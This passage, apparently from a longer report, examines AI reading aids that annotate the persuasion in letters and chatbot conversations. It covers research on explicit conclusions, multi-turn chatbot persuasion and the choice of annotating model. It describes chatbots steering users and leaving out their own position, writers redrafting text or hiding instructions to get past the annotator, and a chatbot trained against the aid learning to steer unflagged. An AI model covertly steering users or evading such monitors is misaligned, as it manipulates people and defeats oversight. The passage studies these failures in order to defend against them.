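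None of these results shows whether people's views move towards a tool's political leanings. This gap is serious because earlier experiments found slants in how models label and edit political text. There also appears to be no published experiment comparing the same reading aid with and without verdicts. The evidence for the fourth premise therefore comes mostly from similar tools, and the best of it supports asking readers questions rather than giving them explanations.

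### Whether stating a conclusion strengthens it

Research on persuasion gives a reason to doubt the premise. O'Keefe's *Standpoint explicitness and persuasive effect* explains why persuaders might be afraid to state their conclusions. An explicit claim gives the audience something to object to, and it may annoy people by spelling out the obvious or seeming pushy. People may also be more convinced by a conclusion they work out for themselves. The designers of a reading aid are counting on the first effect.

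On average, however, experiments have found that messages are more persuasive when they state their conclusions. *Argumentation Explicitness and Persuasive Effect* (1998) summarises O'Keefe's review as finding that better-articulated conclusions are "dependably more persuasive". Cruz (1991), in *Factors Affecting the Suasory Force of Implicit and Explicit Conclusions*, also pooled earlier experiments and found slightly more attitude change when messages stated their conclusions. If the Mill Street writer had added "So the shelter should close", the letter would probably have persuaded a few more readers.

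*Persuasive Success and Normatively Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) examines whether arguing openly makes speakers less persuasive. O'Keefe found that speakers can state their conclusions without losing their audience. This is good for honest speakers, but it also suggests that a reading aid that states a text's implied conclusion may persuade readers to accept it.

The effect is probably small. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story or present both sides. Across the 30 choices, the median average effect was a correlation of about 0.10. If half of all readers are persuaded overall, that is roughly the difference between persuading 55 readers in 100 and persuading 45. The prediction intervals, which give the range of effects to expect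 in a new study, typically included both positive and negative values, so the choice that works better on average can easily work worse in a new case.

The effect also seems to depend on whether people would otherwise miss the conclusion. *Variations of Standpoint Explicitness in Advertising* (2010) reports that stating the conclusion gave no advantage in advertisements, where everybody knows the conclusion is to buy the product. A note on the Mill Street letter is therefore most likely to persuade people who would have missed the writer's point.

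Awareness of persuasion may also affect whether readers want to judge for themselves. In *The trustworthy brand*, Martin and Strong (2016) found that consumers who were alert to marketing tactics preferred comparative advertisements that let them decide which brand was better, while other consumers showed no preference. A reading aid alerts people to tactics, so it might make them less receptive to conclusions that others draw for them. But Martin and Strong measured opinions of brands, and people may respond differently to a political letter.

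The biggest difference between these experiments and a reading aid is that in the experiments the persuader states the conclusion ("the shelter should close"), while a reading aid attributes it to someone else ("the letter implies that the shelter should close"). That may prompt readers to ask whether the writer is right, but it may not, because people forget where they learned things. Harris's listeners remembered implied claims as stated ones, and readers could similarly remember "the shelter caused the closures" and forget that the aid had only attributed it to a letter.

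An experiment could settle much of this by giving similar readers one of four versions:

1. The letter alone.
2. The letter with a last sentence in which the writer states the conclusion.
3. The letter with a note saying what it implies.
4. The letter with the same note and a question asking what supports the implied claim.

Half the letters would support their conclusions well and half badly, and the researchers would ask people what they believed both immediately and a week later. If the note increased acceptance of both kinds of conclusion equally, it would help the writers persuade people regardless of how well they supported their conclusions. If it made people accept more of the well-supported conclusions and fewer of the badly supported ones, the fourth premise would hold. A rise in agreement would not in itself be a failure, because some of the conclusions are well supported.

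### When the persuader is an AI

Unlike a letter, a chatbot can adapt its case to one person over many messages. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tracked how such conversations change people's minds. Participants rated their agreement with a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued against the side they leaned towards, usually in four messages, and they rated the claim again after each one. A comparison group discussed something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Those who debated the claim with GPT-5 moved towards its side significantly more than the comparison group. The same was true when the claim concerned a decision in their own lives, and when they spoke instead of typing.

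The average combines two patterns. Of the 84 people in one analysis, 44 hardly changed their views (an average shift of 0.039 on the study's normalised scale). The other 40 shifted much more (0.437), mostly near the start of the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back. A reading aid that commented only at the end would reach many of these people after they had changed their minds.

Commenting early is also difficult because the argument may be spread across several messages. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot about Mill Street. The chatbot first mentions that three shops have closed since March. Then, answering a question about the council, it says that the shelter opened in March. In its third reply, it asks whether the user would feel safe shopping there at night. The aid would have little to report about any one of these replies, but from all three it would report that the chatbot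 is leading the user to blame the shelter. The aid therefore needs to reread the whole conversation after every message and report what the messages so far imply together.

Developers should test such an aid on people rather than simulated readers, because Moore and colleagues found that language models make poor substitutes. When they told an ordinary model to play the person being persuaded, it responded too readily even to a naive persuader. A judge model scored its conversations 64.7 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80.0 for real people's. A simulator that kept an explicit record of linked beliefs, and updated their probabilities after each message, scored 81.3. But because a model assigned these scores, the higher one isn't enough to show that the simulator can replace people in tests of whether a reading aid helps them.

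AI persuasion also differs in style. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) found that language models rely mainly on logic, evidence and structured reasoning, while people lean more on emotion, social pressure and what others have experienced. It suggests that this difference could make deliberate AI persuasion easy to detect. That may be true of detecting that an AI wrote a text, but the same difference makes the steering harder to find. An AI's version of the Mill Street letter might read:

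> Takings on Mill Street fell by 12% between March and June, after the night shelter opened. Falling takings are the most common reason for small shops to close. Moving the shelter would give the remaining shops a chance to recover.

The letter contains no loaded words, rhetorical questions or outsiders, and every sentence offers something that looks like a reason. A detector trained on propaganda by human writers would probably not flag it. But the letter depends on the unstated premise that the shelter caused the fall in takings, and it gives no figures for the same months in earlier years. For text like this, the list of missing premises will likely help readers more than the list of steering moves.

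### Which model should write the notes

When an AI writes the persuasive text, the simplest choice of model to annotate it is that same AI. It already has the whole conversation and any platform instructions that the user can't see. If a company had instructed its chatbot to favour moving the shelter, the chatbot might be the only model whose annotations could reveal this.

But readers would then depend on the persuader to tell them how it was persuading them. Pradhan and colleagues found that models that argued one-sidedly against a user's position seldom presented any view as their own. A model that leaves its position out of a reply may well leave it out of the notes too. The omission needn't be deliberate, because a model whose training has made one side of a question look like common sense may be unable to recognise that its reply was one-sided.

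A second model from the same developer has no earlier reply to stay consistent with. However, it was probably trained on similar data with similar methods, so it is likely to overlook many of the same things. Both models also belong to a company that may not want its product to look manipulative. Moore and colleagues used this arrangement when they had GPT-5.1 label the appeals to logic, emotion and authority in GPT-5's messages. This is convenient, but if both models miss the same kind of appeal, that kind will be missing from the labels.

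An accuracy score won't reveal this problem. Suppose a set of conversations contains 100 steering moves, and the chatbot misses 30 of them when it annotates its own replies. A second model also misses 30 of the 100. What matters is how many it misses among the chatbot's 30:

- If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the second misses about 30% of those 30, so the pair overlook 9 moves.
- If the second model misses 24 of the same 30, the pair overlook 24.

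The second model finds 70% of the moves in both cases, but it recovers 21 of the chatbot's omissions in one case and only 6 in the other. Developers who offer a second model as a safeguard should therefore publish how often it misses the same moves as the chatbot, as well as its accuracy.

A model from a different company avoids the conflict of interest and probably shares fewer blind spots with the chatbot. The two will still share some, because companies train their models on much of the same public text. Zhang and colleagues examined four models' mistakes about election news and found that all four leaned the same way. An outside model also doesn't have access to the platform's hidden instructions, and using it means sending a private conversation to another company.

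On balance, the independent model is the best choice for writing the notes, and the chatbot's own company should have to disclose any instructions that affect its advice. Researchers could test this by secretly instructing a chatbot to steer people toward one view of the shelter, then counting how often each kind of annotator reports the steering. No such comparison appears to exist yet.

### When the text works on the tool

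An independent annotating model can still be swayed by the text it annotates. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) asked five models 30 contested questions about history, politics and religion, first on their own and then after a paragraph of short arguments for one side. With the arguments, every model answered more of the yes-or-no questions in favour of that side. The share rose from 13% to 60% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 10% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B. Arguments taken from other questions had less effect, so the content of the arguments apparently mattered, not just the presence of a one-sided passage.

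Changing an answer in response to arguments is often reasonable, and across all the settings most answers didn't switch to the side the arguments favored. These models were also giving opinions, whereas a reading aid only describes. But a model that has come to accept that the shelter ruined Mill Street might write that a letter "points out" the damage, or stop listing the causal claim as a premise because it now treats it as obvious. A developer can check for this by having the model annotate the Mill Street letter alone, then again after a long essay against the shelter, and confirming that the notes are the same.

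The problem is harder to avoid in long conversations. To catch persuasion that builds up over many messages, the annotator has to read them all, which exposes it to the entire one-sided case. A separate model could first reduce each message to a bare list of claims, but this might remove wording and ordering that help persuade the reader.

A persuader with access to the reading aid can also deliberately evade it by rewriting a text until the notes look harmless. If the aid flags nine in ten persuasive drafts, and the results for different drafts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 drafts gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Drafts of the same letter resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, but a language model can write 2,000 drafts as easily as 20. Modzelewski and colleagues found that models became much worse at detecting persuasion when another model had rewritten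 a text to be subtler, even though the rewriting wasn't aimed at a particular detector. A writer could also hide instructions to the annotating model in a web page, in text too small or faint for people to notice.

The cleaned-up letter may persuade fewer people, in which case the aid has done some good by making the writer give up the most effective wording. But readers may wrongly take an empty list of steering moves as proof that a text is honest, which is another case of the implied truth effect. It would help never to label a text "clean", to show the implied conclusion even when there is nothing else to report, and to use several models so that a writer can't practise on just one. The remaining protection is readers' own skill, and Danry et al. (2025) argue for teaching people to spot logically invalid arguments as a defence against AI-driven misinformation.

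AI developers could create the same problem by accident. Suppose a company used a reading aid during training and lowered a chatbot's reward whenever the aid flagged its replies. The chatbot might learn to stop steering people, or it might learn to steer them in ways the aid doesn't flag. The aid's reports would look the same in both cases, so the company would have to measure what people believe before and after they talk to the chatbot to tell which had happened.
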